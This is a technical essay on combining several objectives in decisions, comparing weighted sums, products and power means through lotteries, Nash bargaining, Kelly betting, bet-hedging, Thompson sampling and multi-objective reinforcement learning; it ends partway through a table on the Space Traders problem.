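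Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues prove the result for equal weights in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) and describe it as folklore. They study groups that choose a public project by lottery, so each objective is one person's expected benefit. They call a lottery that passes the test proportionally fair. The weighted test appears in *Lower Bounds for the Fair Resource Allocation Problem* (Allybokus, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2018), where the objectives are the bandwidths of connections that share a network.

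The test gives the earlier result for exclusive targets. Option $i$ yields $a_i$ on its own target and nothing elsewhere, so its sum is $w_ia_i/(a_ip_i)=w_i/p_i$, which equals 1 only if $p_i=w_i$. The test also shows which way to correct bad odds. With three equally weighted targets and odds of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sums are about 0.67, 1.11 and 1.67, so the decision-maker should shift some probability from the first target to the others, especially the third.

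### When the compromise enters

Option C, which yields $c$ on both objectives, can now compete with A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1). With equal weights, the even lottery between A and B has expected results of one half each. The sum for C is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{c}{1/2}+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{c}{1/2} = 2c.$$

The even lottery is therefore optimal as long as $c$ is at most 0.5. When $c$ exceeds 0.5, the optimal policy is "always C", because its expected results are $(c,c)$ and the sums for A and B are both $1/(2c)$, which is below 1. If $c$ is 0.6, for example, "always C" scores 0.36 and the even lottery scores 0.25.

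The threshold falls as the number of targets rises. With $n$ equally weighted targets, a compromise that yields $c$ on each has a sum of $nc$, so it beats equal odds if $c>1/n$. With ten targets, an option that achieves slightly more than a tenth of the maximum on each is better than choosing among ten specialists at random. The case for equal odds is therefore weakest when there are many targets and at least one option does moderately well on all of them.

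The best policy may mix a lopsided compromise with another option. Suppose C yields (0.8, 0.4). Its sum at the even lottery is 1.2, so giving C some probability raises the score. "Always C" isn't optimal, because the sum for B is then 1.25. The best policy picks C with probability 5/6 and B with probability 1/6, and its expected results are about (0.67, 0.5). The sums for C and B are then both 1, while the sum for A is 0.75, so A gets no probability. This lottery scores about 0.333, compared with 0.32 for "always C".

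When one option fully serves several targets, the best odds depend on the targets each option serves rather than on the number of options. Suppose there are three equally weighted targets, and one option hits the first two while another hits the third. A fair coin between the options scores 1/8, or 0.125. The best lottery picks the first option with probability 2/3, its share of the total weight, and scores 4/27, or about 0.148. The same principle appears when people use the product to divide a budget among public projects. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) reports that when all members of a group approve of the same project, the share of the budget spent on projects that an average member approves of is at least the group's share of the population.

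Each objective is also guaranteed at least its weight's share of its best possible result. Let $b_i$ be the most that any option yields on objective $i$. The sum for the option that yields $b_i$ is at least $w_ib_i/V_i$ and can't exceed 1, so $V_i\ge w_ib_i$. With only A and B, each objective gets exactly this minimum, which is half of its best possible result. Allybokus and colleagues point out that the guarantee becomes very weak when there are many objectives, and improve on it for networks by counting only the weights of connections that compete for the same links.

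The test also gives a formula for the weights in the fungibility theorem. The best lottery maximises the sum of the results weighted by $w_i/V_i$.

### What the test has in common with betting

The same test applies to Kelly betting, a rule for choosing how much of one's money to stake. The objectives are the bettor's wealth after each possible outcome, and the weights are the probabilities of the outcomes. The algebra is the same, but the $p$'s are now shares of the bettor's money, so the bettor doesn't choose at random.

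In Harwood's example, a bet on a fair coin returns the stake plus ten times the stake after heads, and nothing after tails. Each unit of money yields (11, 0) if bet and (1, 1) if kept as cash. A bettor who maximises expected wealth stakes everything and has a 50 per cent chance of ruin. The Kelly bettor stakes 9/20 of their wealth and ends with 5.5 times the starting wealth after heads and 0.55 times after tails. When each option's payoffs are divided by these multiples and weighted by probability, they sum to exactly 1 for both the bet ($\tfrac12\cdot 11/5.5$) and cash ($\tfrac12(1/5.5+1/0.55)$).

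When a bettor holds only cash, every $V_i$ is 1 and the sum for a bet is its expected return. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) states the resulting rule, which is to make no bet if and only if every available bet has an expected return of at most 1 per unit staked.

### Why the proof needs lotteries, and benefits

The test, like the fungibility theorem, can fail without lotteries. If $c$ is 0.4 and the decision-maker can choose only A, B or C, C has the highest product, 0.16, but the sum for A is 1.25. According to *Harm Ratio* (2024), if lotteries make the achievable set convex and the usual technical conditions hold, some outcome maximises the product, and every outcome that does so is proportionally fair.

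The results also have to be benefits rather than costs. In the earlier choice between costs of (9, 0) and (0, 9), always taking the same action would minimise the product of the expected costs, at zero, but the whole cost would fall on one objective. The even lottery would be the worst choice under this rule, because it has the largest product.

Cookson and colleagues show that harms can't be handled just by changing the sign of the benefits. All proportionally fair lotteries over benefits have the same value vector, but with harms, several lotteries with different expected costs can count as solutions, and some can treat people very unfairly. They propose converting the harms into benefits first, which gives some fairness in every problem but loses stronger guarantees that other solutions offer in special cases.

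### Power means

The product is one of a family of aggregation functions called power means. For a number $r$ other than zero, the weighted power mean of the expected results is

$$\left(\sum_i w_iV_i^r\right)^{1/r}.$$

The weighted power mean with exponent $r$ is the weighted sum at $r=1$. At $r=1/2$, it ranks policies by a weighted sum of square roots. As $r$ approaches 0, it approaches the weighted product, and as $r$ goes towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest result, which is the score maximin uses.

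For exclusive targets with payoffs $a_i$, the best odds have an exact formula whenever $r$ is below 1. Ranking by the power mean is the same as ranking by $\sum_i w_i(a_ip_i)^r/r$. A small increase in $p_i$ raises this sum at the rate $w_ia_i^rp_i^{r-1}$. If the rate were higher for one target than for another, the decision-maker could gain by moving some chance to it, so at the best odds all the rates are equal. Solving for $p_i$ gives

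$$p_i \propto (w_ia_i^r)^{1/(1-r)}.$$

Dividing by the total makes the odds add up to 1. Every target has a nonzero chance, because the rate grows without limit as $p_i$ approaches zero. The sum is concave when $r$ is below 1, so it has a maximum where the rates are equal.

Take two equally weighted targets, and let a hit on the first pay 2 and a hit on the second pay 1.

| $r$ | Chance of the first target | Expected results |
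|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.998 | 1.996 and 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 1.333 and 0.333 |
| 0 (the product) | 0.500 | 1.000 and 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.414 | 0.828 and 0.586 |
| −9 | 0.349 | 0.698 and 0.651 |
| towards minus infinity | 0.333 | 0.667 and 0.667 |

When $r$ is close to 1, almost all the chance goes to the target with the largest $w_ia_i$. At $r=0$ the odds equal the weights, whatever the payoffs. When $r$ is negative, a target with a larger payoff gets a smaller chance, because it needs fewer hits to reach the same result. As $r \to -\infty$, the odds become proportional to $1/a_i$, whatever the weights, so the expected results become equal.

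The product is therefore the only member of the family for which the optimal odds don't depend on the sizes of the payoffs. In the earlier example with the sum of square roots, improving B from (0, 1) to (0, 2) lowered the optimal probability of choosing A from 1/2 to 1/3. Under the product, it would have stayed at 1/2.

If the weights and payoffs are all equal, however, the formula gives $p_i=1/n$ for every $r$ below 1. The appeal of equal odds in that case is therefore no reason to prefer the product to the sum of square roots. The aggregation functions give different odds only when the targets differ in weight or payoff, or when an option serves more than one target.

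Economists know the formula from the theory of consumer spending. A shopper divides a fixed budget among goods, much as the decision-maker divides a total probability of 1 among targets, and the price of a unit of result on target $i$ is $1/a_i$. In *An Application of Hölder's Inequality to Economics*, Otterson (2020) uses an inequality related to the one here to derive the share of the budget spent on each good, and finds that these shares equal the weights at $r=0$, whatever the prices. At $r=1$, the shopper buys only the good with the most value per unit of cost (*Large-Scale Contextual Market Equilibrium Computation through Deep Learning*, 2024).

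Economists call the quantity $1/(1-r)$ in the exponent the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily the shopper swaps one good for another when prices change. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024) obtains the sum, the product and the minimum as the limits when this elasticity goes to infinity, one and zero respectively. Network engineers use the same family with the parameter $\alpha=1-r$, so $\alpha=0$ gives the sum and $\alpha=1$ gives the product. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* observes that the right value of $\alpha$ for a given application isn't obvious. The mathematics gives the best odds once someone has chosen $r$, but a decision-maker with unequal payoffs needs some other reason to choose $r=0$.

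## Why multiply the objectives instead of adding them?

In some problems the product is a probability that the decision-maker cares about. Suppose two rescuers set out towards two valleys, each with a stranded climber. They can't communicate, neither has time to visit both valleys, and the mission succeeds only if both climbers get help. The rescuers are identical and know the same things, so they follow the same policy. Under a deterministic policy they both walk into the same valley and the mission fails. If each of them independently picks the first valley with probability $p$, the mission succeeds with probability

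$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p = 2p(1-p),$$

which is largest at $p=1/2$, where it equals 1/2.

Multiplying needs no fairness argument here, because the product arises from two independent events that must both happen. With $n$ rescuers and $n$ valleys, the chance of success is the product of the probabilities times the number of ways to send one rescuer to each valley, so equal probabilities are again best. For three rescuers and three valleys, that chance is 6/27, or about 22 per cent.

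Small changes to the story remove the justification. If somebody numbers the rescuers in advance and gives each number its own valley, they always succeed without randomising. If they both act on a single coin toss, they always fail. And if one rescue is better than none, the product is the wrong score. Suppose the first valley holds three climbers and the second holds one, and a single rescuer can help everyone in a valley. The expected number of people rescued is

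$$3\left(1-(1-p)^2\right)+\left(1-p^2\right) = 1+6p-4p^2.$$

This is largest at $p=3/4$, where it is 3.25, compared with 3 for a fair coin. The rescuers should still randomise, but with odds that don't maximise the product.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's original version of the absent-minded driver has a similar structure. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a motorway. His home is at the second exit, and reaching it is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both exits leads to a motel, worth 1. At an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

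Without a lottery he has two plans. "Always exit" is worth 0 and "always continue" is worth 1. If he continues with probability $q$ at each exit, his expected payoff is

$$4q(1-q)+q^2 = 4q-3q^2.$$

A fair coin gives 1.25. The best choice is $q=2/3$, which gives 4/3.

The term $q(1-q)$ appears because the driver gets home only by continuing once and exiting once, just as the rescuers succeed only by splitting up. The best probability of continuing isn't 1/2 because the motel is also worth something. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation by Isbell, in which the decision-maker is an organisation whose agents want the same thing but act at different times on one simple instruction. The driver at the two exits then becomes two identical agents. Isbell also proved that randomising along the way can beat every fixed plan only if the decision-maker might face the same situation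 twice in one run without being able to tell the two occasions apart, so forgetting a fact learned earlier isn't enough.

Researchers disagree about what the driver should do once he reaches an exit. Under the best plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so at any exit he should think it 60 per cent likely to be the first. If he could then choose a new probability of continuing for the rest of the trip, he would choose 1/3 instead of 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find this paradoxical. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a reply to them, accepts that the considerations at the bar and at the exit differ but denies any inconsistency.

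The conflict disappears if we treat the driver at each exit as a separate agent who takes the other's behaviour as given. When the other agent continues with probability 2/3, exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6, so neither agent has a reason to deviate from the plan.

### Nash's bargaining solution

Most objectives don't have to succeed together in this way, but bargaining theory offers another argument for multiplying. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash asked what two people should agree on when both can gain by cooperating. He assumed each person has a utility function, which scores outcomes so that the person prefers lotteries with higher expected scores. These scores have no natural zero or unit. Nash set each person's zero at what they get if the two don't cooperate, now usually called the disagreement point, and left the units open.

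He then imposed four conditions on the agreement:

- No available agreement is better for both people.
- If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Removing options that they wouldn't have agreed on leaves the agreement as it was.
- Rescaling either person's utility makes no difference.

The only agreement that always meets these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two gains.

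The proof relies on lotteries. We can choose units so that the agreement with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. If the two people can agree to draw lots, the set of achievable gains is convex, and no point in it has gains that add up to more than 2. Suppose it contained (3, 0), for example. The two people could follow that agreement with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and stay with (1, 1) otherwise. The product of their expected gains would be $(1+2\varepsilon)(1-\varepsilon)$, which exceeds 1 whenever $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1/2, and this contradicts the assumption that (1, 1) has the largest product.

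All the achievable points therefore lie on or below the line where the gains add up to 2. We can enlarge the set to a square that has one side on that line and is unchanged when the two people swap places. The first two conditions make (1, 1) the agreement for the square. Removing the added points doesn't change the agreement, so it is also (1, 1) for the original set.

Nash remarks that a fair bargain may be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. If the only options are A, with payoffs (1, 0), and B, with payoffs (0, 1), and both people get nothing without a deal, they should toss a fair coin.

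In his own numerical example, however, the best bargain involves no lottery. Bill and Jack can barter their nine goods but have no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill keeps the ball, which he values at 2 and Jack values at 1, the gains are 14 and 4. The sum rises from 17 to 18, but the product falls to 56.

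The trade with the largest sum depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If Nash had written all of Jack's utilities ten times larger, they would have described the same preferences, and the same trade would still have had the largest product. Maximising the sum, however, would have required Bill to hand over all five of his goods and receive at most the pen. This is a good reason to multiply when nobody knows how to compare units of different objectives.

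### Objections to multiplying like a bargainer

The product follows from Nash's conditions, but people can reasonably reject them. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a different unique solution from a different set of four axioms. Nash's condition about removing options is the easiest to doubt. Suppose the two people who would toss a coin between A and B learn that the second person can no longer get more than 0.5. Under Nash's solution each still gets 0.5, which is now the second person's best possible result but only half of the first person's. Nash argues that people who would have settled on a bargain anyway should be willing to rule out alternatives to it in advance.

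The solution depends on the disagreement point as well as the conditions. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, writes it as a separate "status quo" point, $(s_1,s_2)$, so the product becomes $(x-s_1)(y-s_2)$. If the first person can get 0.4 without a deal and the second gets nothing, the best lottery between A and B maximises $(p-0.4)(1-p)$, which means picking A with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5.

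When two people bargain, the disagreement point is what they get if talks fail. Someone who multiplies their own objectives has no such talks, so they have to choose the zero in some other way, perhaps as the result of doing nothing or the worst result on offer.

A bargainer can also refuse any deal that brings no gain, so the product gives such a deal a score of zero. When one person multiplies objectives, an option that scores zero on any of them gets a total score of zero, however trivial that objective is. Suppose a clinic can save 100 patients a year and keep hopeless records, or save one patient and keep perfect records. The value vectors are (100, 0) and (1, 1). With equal weights, the product is largest when the clinic chooses perfect records about half the time, which saves an average of only 50 patients a year.

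If the clinic gives the records a weight of 1 per cent, it chooses them about 1 per cent of the time and expects to save 99 patients. The small weight limits the loss to about one patient, but saving 100 patients every year still scores zero. The clinic should probably stop treating the records as an objective, or use them only to break ties.

### Growth that compounds

Multiplying is also justified when results compound. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and can bet on them at even money. Suppose each tip is right with probability 0.6. Betting everything every time maximises expected wealth, which grows by 20 per cent per bet, but the first wrong tip leaves the gambler with nothing.

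If the gambler instead bets a fraction $f$ of their current wealth each time, every win multiplies it by $1+f$ and every loss by $1-f$. In the long run about 60 per cent of the bets win, so the average growth factor approaches

$$(1+f)^{0.6}(1-f)^{0.4}.$$

This is largest at $f=0.2$, where wealth grows by about 2 per cent per bet.

Kelly says that the rule follows from how wealth grows, not from how the gambler values money. Wealth multiplies from bet to bet, so its logarithm is a sum, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. The rule is wrong, he says, for a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, because his results add up over the weeks instead of multiplying.

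Kelly's gambler divides money between outcomes and needs no lottery. A single plant can't divide itself between two ways of growing, but a population of plants can if each one develops at random. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and a plant leaves four offspring if it suits the year and none if it doesn't. Each seed independently becomes the wet-year type with probability $p$. In a large population, a wet year then multiplies the number of plants by $4p$ and a dry year by $4(1-p)$. The arithmetic mean of the two is

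$$\tfrac12\cdot 4p+\tfrac12\cdot 4(1-p)=2,$$

whatever $p$ is. The geometric mean is

$$\sqrt{4p\cdot 4(1-p)} = 4\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which reaches 2 only when $p$ is one half. The table shows what this means over ten years.

| Chance of the wet-year type | Expected growth over ten years | Growth after five wet and five dry years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024-fold | extinct |
| 0.9 | 1,024-fold | 6-fold |
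| 0.7 | 1,024-fold | 428-fold |
| 0.5 | 1,024-fold | 1,024-fold |

The population grows steadily only if the seeds draw their types independently. If a single coin toss each year decided the type of every seed, each seed would still have even odds, but all the plants would live or die together. The population would survive ten years with probability 1/1,024, and if it did, it would be about a million times larger, so the expected growth would still be 1,024-fold.

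### Samuelson's objection

Economists disagree about whether the growth argument also bears on what people should want. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, Samuelson (1971) argued against the belief that maximising the geometric mean at every stage will maximise, or nearly maximise, expected utility if the sequence is long enough.

With the 60 per cent tips, a gambler who values every pound equally should bet everything each time. This multiplies expected wealth by $1.2^N$ after $N$ bets, compared with $1.04^N$ under Kelly's rule. A more cautious gambler, whose utility is minus one divided by wealth, should stake about 10 per cent of their wealth each time, half of Kelly's amount. Both stakes stay the same however many bets remain, so a longer series doesn't bring either gambler closer to Kelly's rule.

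Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprint of a 1979 note, concedes that someone who follows Kelly's rule will almost certainly end up richer than he will, but he prefers to act on his own, different tastes for risk. The two positions are compatible because Kelly's rule is very likely to produce more wealth in the long run than any other fixed rule, but a person may also care how far ahead or behind they end up.

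The rule can also lead to large losses. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts that the objections are correct in theory but defends the rule as useful. He reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with an expected profit of 14 per cent, in which gamblers start with 1,000. Of 1,000 gamblers who followed Kelly's rule, 166 finished with more than 100,000, and the median was 17,269. But 130 failed to finish ahead, and the worst result was 18. When gamblers staked half as much, the worst result rose to 145, but only one gambler finished above 100,000.

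According to *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, Kelly's rule can need a very large number of plays to come out ahead when investments are risky, though a moderate number may be enough when the risk is low. Even someone who cares only about growth could measure it differently. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, for example, divides the average logarithm of growth by its standard deviation. On a bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning at even money, maximising this measure means staking nothing.

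The choice between the geometric and arithmetic averages matters most when the stakes are large. Harwood shows that they lead to nearly the same decisions when gains and losses are small compared with what one already has. He imagines a population of a million that, in each generation, either grows by 50 per cent or shrinks by 40 per cent, with equal probability. Its expected size after 100 generations is over 100 million, but typically only about 5,000 people are left. If the changes were a tenth as large, the population would grow by about 0.5 per cent per generation according to the arithmetic average and about 0.4 per cent according to the geometric average.

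In an experiment reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants behaved roughly as if their utility was logarithmic when gains and losses compounded, and roughly as if it was linear when they added up. This supports the growth account as a description of behaviour, but it doesn't settle Samuelson's objection, which concerns what a person ought to do given their tastes.

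### Garrabrant's geometric rationality

Garrabrant applies the product to a single learner who is unsure how the world works. The learner chooses an action each day, sees the result, and assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a best action, the one with the highest expected reward if that hypothesis is true.

He compares three decision rules. The learner could maximise expected reward, averaged over all the hypotheses. Or it could hold a vote, and choose the action that is the favourite of the most probable group of hypotheses. Neither rule gives any reason to randomise. The third rule looks at the chance that the learner will take each hypothesis's favourite action, and maximises the product of those chances, weighted by the probabilities of the hypotheses. If hypothesis $h$ has probability $w_h$ and favourite action $a_h$, the score is

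$$\prod_h P(\text{choose } a_h)^{w_h}.$$

When a different option is best under each hypothesis, maximising this score gives Thompson sampling, in which the learner chooses each option with the probability it assigns to that option being best. This rule is usually stated directly rather than derived from an objective that the learner maximises.

His main argument for the third rule is about learning. Suppose one hypothesis is correct about everything except that it predicts wolves will eat anyone who takes a certain path. If the learner gives this hypothesis enough probability, the learner will never take the path under either of the other rules. The learner therefore never tests the false prediction, and the hypothesis never loses credibility.

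A common remedy is to take a random action now and then. But a learner that does this at a constant rate keeps making needless mistakes, and one that explores less and less may never find out whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose the learner explores on day $t$ with probability $1/t$, and the hypothesis predicts wolves only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chance that the learner never explores on any of those days is about 29 per cent.

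Under Thompson sampling, the learner acts on the true hypothesis with a probability equal to the one it currently assigns to that hypothesis. If that hypothesis starts with a nonzero probability, the learner will sometimes take the path and find no wolves. The false hypothesis then becomes less probable, and the chance of choosing correctly approaches 1. The learner stops experimenting once the hypotheses agree.

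The argument depends on mistakes being survivable. If a learner using Thompson sampling thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of wolves on a path that saves one minute, it takes the path with probability 0.9. A learner that maximised expected reward would avoid the path if being eaten were bad enough. Thompson sampling depends only on which action is best under each hypothesis, not on how much is at stake. Garrabrant counts a similar feature of the voting rule as an advantage, because a far-fetched hypothesis can't dominate the decision just because it predicts an enormous reward. But the same feature means that a plausible hypothesis gets no extra weight for predicting disaster.

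His model also counts only the next day's reward. If it counted rewards on later days too, even a learner that maximised expected reward could have a reason to try the path, because what it learned would be useful afterwards.

### What to average and what to multiply

Thompson sampling and Nash bargaining both average the possible results within each part and multiply across parts, where the parts are hypotheses in Thompson sampling and people in Nash bargaining. Garrabrant calls the line between averaging and multiplying the AM–GM boundary, after the arithmetic and geometric means. Inside the boundary, one part may lose everything if the total rises, which he describes as allowing the parts to exploit each other. Multiplying across the boundary protects each part from this, because the product is zero if any part gets nothing.

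How situations are grouped into hypotheses can change the decision. Suppose a learner assigns a probability of 40 per cent to one hypothesis and 60 per cent to another, and the second covers two equally likely situations. One specialised action earns a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second, another does the reverse, and a compromise earns 0.8 in both. If the learner treats the two situations as one hypothesis, it averages over them and chooses the compromise 60 per cent of the time. If it treats them as two hypotheses with 30 per cent each, it chooses each specialised action 30 per cent of the time and never chooses the compromise. When one of these two situations is the real one, the split reduces the average reward for that 60 per cent of choices from 0.8 to 0.5.

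Garrabrant recognises that one part with a lot at stake can dominate all the others if the boundary is too wide, and that the learner may never maximise anything if it is too narrow. He thinks the right boundary depends on context, and offers no formula for finding it.

Whether multiplying conflicts with expected utility depends on whether the objectives belong to one person or to several. Nash assumed that each individual finds a lottery between two equally desirable prospects as desirable as either prospect. Someone who multiplies their own objectives violates this assumption, because "always A" and "always B" both score 0 but a fair coin toss between them scores 1/4. Nash's solution does not violate it, because he applied the assumption to each bargainer and not to the pair. A defender of the product can reply that a person with several objectives is more like a group than like one bargainer.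 Someone who accepts the assumption for every decision-maker, including groups, will reject this reply and see no gain in tossing the coin.

### Nash welfare in step-by-step decisions

When the objectives are the interests of different people, economists call the geometric mean of their results Nash welfare. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) study how to maximise it over a sequence of decisions in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*. In their example, a robot taxi serves two neighbourhoods and has time for three moves. It can complete three rides in the first neighbourhood (3, 0), two in the second (0, 2), or one in each with a drive in between (1, 1). Maximising Nash welfare selects the balanced option, which no weighted sum would select.

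To carry out that option, the taxi has to serve the first neighbourhood and then leave it. A rule that depends only on where the taxi is can't make it do both. More generally, the best next step depends on what each person has already received. Suppose the results so far are (0, 10), and the taxi can now add either (1, 1) or (10, 0). Adding (10, 0) gives a total of (10, 10), with a product of 100, while adding (1, 1) gives (1, 11), with a product of only 11. So (10, 0) is much better here, even though (1, 1) has the larger product on its own.

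The usual Bellman equation does not depend on past rewards, so Peng and colleagues extend it to track them and the number of steps left. Their algorithm records the reward each person has accumulated, rounded down to a point on a grid, because recording every possible history would take far too long. They prove that, when the number of objectives is fixed and the score changes smoothly, the algorithm gets close to the best policy without its running time growing exponentially in the number of states.

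Nash welfare is calculated for each run before the expectation is taken, because a policy can have good expected results and still score zero in every run. For example, the taxi could toss a fair coin between three rides in the first neighbourhood and two in the second. Its expected results would be (1.5, 1), with a product of 1.5, compared with 1 for the balanced option. But in every run, one neighbourhood would get no rides, so the product would be zero.

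## Should the objectives be balanced on average or in every single run?

Most of the gains from randomising described so far depend on applying the aggregation function to expected results. The main objection to such lotteries is that nobody receives an expected result. In the robot taxi example, one neighbourhood gets no rides whichever way the coin lands.

### Two formulas

Let $G$ be the list of results from a single run, with one number for each objective, and let $f$ be the aggregation function. The results vary from run to run because of the decision-maker's own lotteries and because of chance in the world. A decision-maker who wants balance on average maximises

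$$f(\mathbb{E}[G]),$$

and one who wants balance in every run maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[f(G)].$$

The literature calls these criteria scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. They agree when $f$ is a weighted sum, because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations. When $f$ is concave, $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$ is never larger than $f(\mathbb{E}[G])$, by Jensen's inequality. Any gap comes from variation between runs. For example, if $f$ is the sum of square roots, the even lottery between A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1) has an expected return of (0.5, 0.5), which scores about 1.41, but each run scores 1.

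Rodriguez-Soto illustrates the choice with two cases. A navigation system picks a commuter's route every day, and the commuter cares about average travel time over months or years, so balance on average is the right criterion. A patient may have only one chance to choose a treatment and can't average its consequences over repeated attempts, so balance in every run is more appropriate.

Either criterion can suit the same activity. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter with a flexible employer can make up for late days with early ones, but one who is fined for every late arrival needs each journey to go well. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes commuters who must keep to a monthly travel budget and be on time at least 75 per cent of the time, and others who can't be late on any day.

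Researchers haven't always made this choice deliberately. Most work on reinforcement learning with several objectives has balanced them on average, often without saying so, while game theorists mostly balance them in every run.

### How the criterion reverses the ranking

Suppose the compromise C yields 0.4 on both objectives and the score is the product of the two results. The even lottery between A and B has expected results of 0.5 and 0.5, so when the score is calculated from expected results, the lottery gets 0.25 and C gets 0.16. When the score is calculated for each run, the lottery always gets zero, because it yields either (1, 0) or (0, 1), while C still gets 0.16.

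For two objectives, the expected product equals the product of the expected results plus their covariance, which measures how much the two results rise and fall together. Under the even lottery, one objective gains exactly when the other loses, so the covariance is −0.25, which cancels the product of the expected results and leaves an expected product of zero. C always gives the same results, so its covariance is zero.

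Mixing in some of C doesn't produce a policy that is best under both criteria. Suppose the decision-maker chooses C with probability $q$ and otherwise tosses a fair coin between A and B. The score for balance on average is $(0.5-0.1q)^2$, which falls as $q$ rises, and the score for balance in every run is $0.16q$, which rises. The best $q$ is therefore 0 under the first criterion and 1 under the second.

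How good C must be to beat the even lottery also depends on the aggregation function. Under balance on average, C wins if $c$ exceeds 0.5, whether the score is the sum, the sum of the square roots or the product. Under balance in every run, the threshold is still 0.5 for the sum, but it is 0.25 for the sum of the square roots, because $2\sqrt{c}$ only has to exceed 1. For the product the threshold is zero, so any compromise that is positive on both objectives beats the lottery.

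### What counts as a run

A series of choices can count as a single run. For example, someone might choose among A, B and C on each of 20 working days, with $c$ still at 0.4, and then multiply the month's average result on one objective by its average result on the other.

| Plan for the month | Product of expected results | Expected product of the month's results |
|---|---|---|
| Toss once, then choose A or B every day | 0.25 | 0 |
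| Toss afresh every day | 0.25 | 0.2375 |
| Choose C every day | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Alternate between A and B | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the coin is tossed afresh on each of $N$ days, the expected product is $\tfrac14(1-1/N)$. This is zero for a single day, exceeds C's 0.16 from $N=3$ and approaches 0.25 as $N$ grows. If one toss decides the whole month, the product is always zero, because one objective gets nothing all month.

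Both kinds of toss have the same expected results, so they score the same when the objectives are balanced on average. Anyone who defends a lottery because its results will even out therefore has to toss often enough within the period that matters, and even then the results will even out only approximately. A commuter who is on time with probability 0.75 each day, independently of other days, will miss a target of 15 punctual days out of 20 in about 38 per cent of months.

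### Why lotteries add nothing when every run counts

When each run is scored separately, no lottery over fixed policies can beat the best fixed policy. The table gives an example, in which alternating does better than tossing. However curved $f$ is, it turns each run into a single number before the averaging, so the expected score is linear in the lottery's odds and the proof for a single objective applies. Kuhn's theorem extends this result to policies that randomise during a run.

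The fixed policies in this argument must be allowed to use the history of the run. For example, someone who alternates between A and B has to know which one came last. As with Nash welfare, the planner has to keep track of past rewards because, as Hayes and colleagues explain, a curved score of the total reward doesn't split into a score for the past plus a score for the future.

### Policies without memory

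A decision-maker who can't use the history may still gain from a lottery. Suppose they face the same choice between A and B at every step, forever, and each step's reward counts half as much as the previous one's. The rewards on the two objectives then add up to $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$. The score is the product of the two totals.

Without memory, the only deterministic policies are "always A" and "always B", and both score zero. A decision-maker who picks A with probability $p$ at every step has an expected score of $\tfrac83p(1-p)$, which peaks at 2/3 when $p=1/2$. With memory, the decision-maker can choose A once and B ever after, which gives totals of (1, 1) and a score of 1. This is the highest possible score, because two totals that add up to 2 can't have a larger product.

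As with the absent-minded driver, randomising partly makes up for the missing memory. Randomising at each step makes it very unlikely that either objective will get nothing, but a plan that uses memory can balance the objectives exactly.

This example also limits one of Rodriguez-Soto's results. For balance on average, the paper proves that if $f$ is continuous and there are finitely many states and actions, some policy without memory is optimal from any given state, though it may have to randomise. In the example, tossing a fair coin at each step gives expected totals of (1, 1), the best possible balance on average.

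Rodriguez-Soto extends the theorem to balance in every run by assuming, without proof, that policies without memory can produce every return that policies with memory can. The example satisfies this assumption, because a toss at each step can produce any possible division of the total. But the best policy without memory scores 2/3, while a policy with memory scores 1, so the extension can hold only when the comparison is limited to policies without memory.

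A similar correction applies to an example in which one action yields (1, 0), the other yields (0, 1000), and each step counts a tenth as much as the one before. The score is the sum of the two totals if both are positive, and a negative number otherwise. Among policies without memory, only the two that always take the same action have a negative score, although Rodriguez-Soto dismisses all of them for having one. A policy that picks the first action with probability 0.01 at every step will almost surely take both actions, and its expected score is about 1,100.

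No policy is best in that example, with or without memory. If the decision-maker takes the first action just once, the score is about 112 when they take it at the first step, 1,011 at the second and 1,101 at the third. Waiting longer always brings the score closer to 1,111, but they must take the action eventually, because otherwise the first objective gets nothing.

### The Space Traders problem

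*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) gives an example of a lottery that beats a fixed policy on average results. A spaceship must deliver goods to another planet and return with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow indirect route that never fails, a faster direct route on which pirates stop one trip in ten, or a teleporter that takes no time but fails 15 per cent of the time. The mission succeeds only if the ship completes both legs.

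The three options on each leg make nine deterministic policies. The aim is to minimise expected time while keeping the chance of success above 88 per cent. The table shows five of the nine policies and a lottery.

| Outward leg | Return leg | Chance of success | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22.0 |
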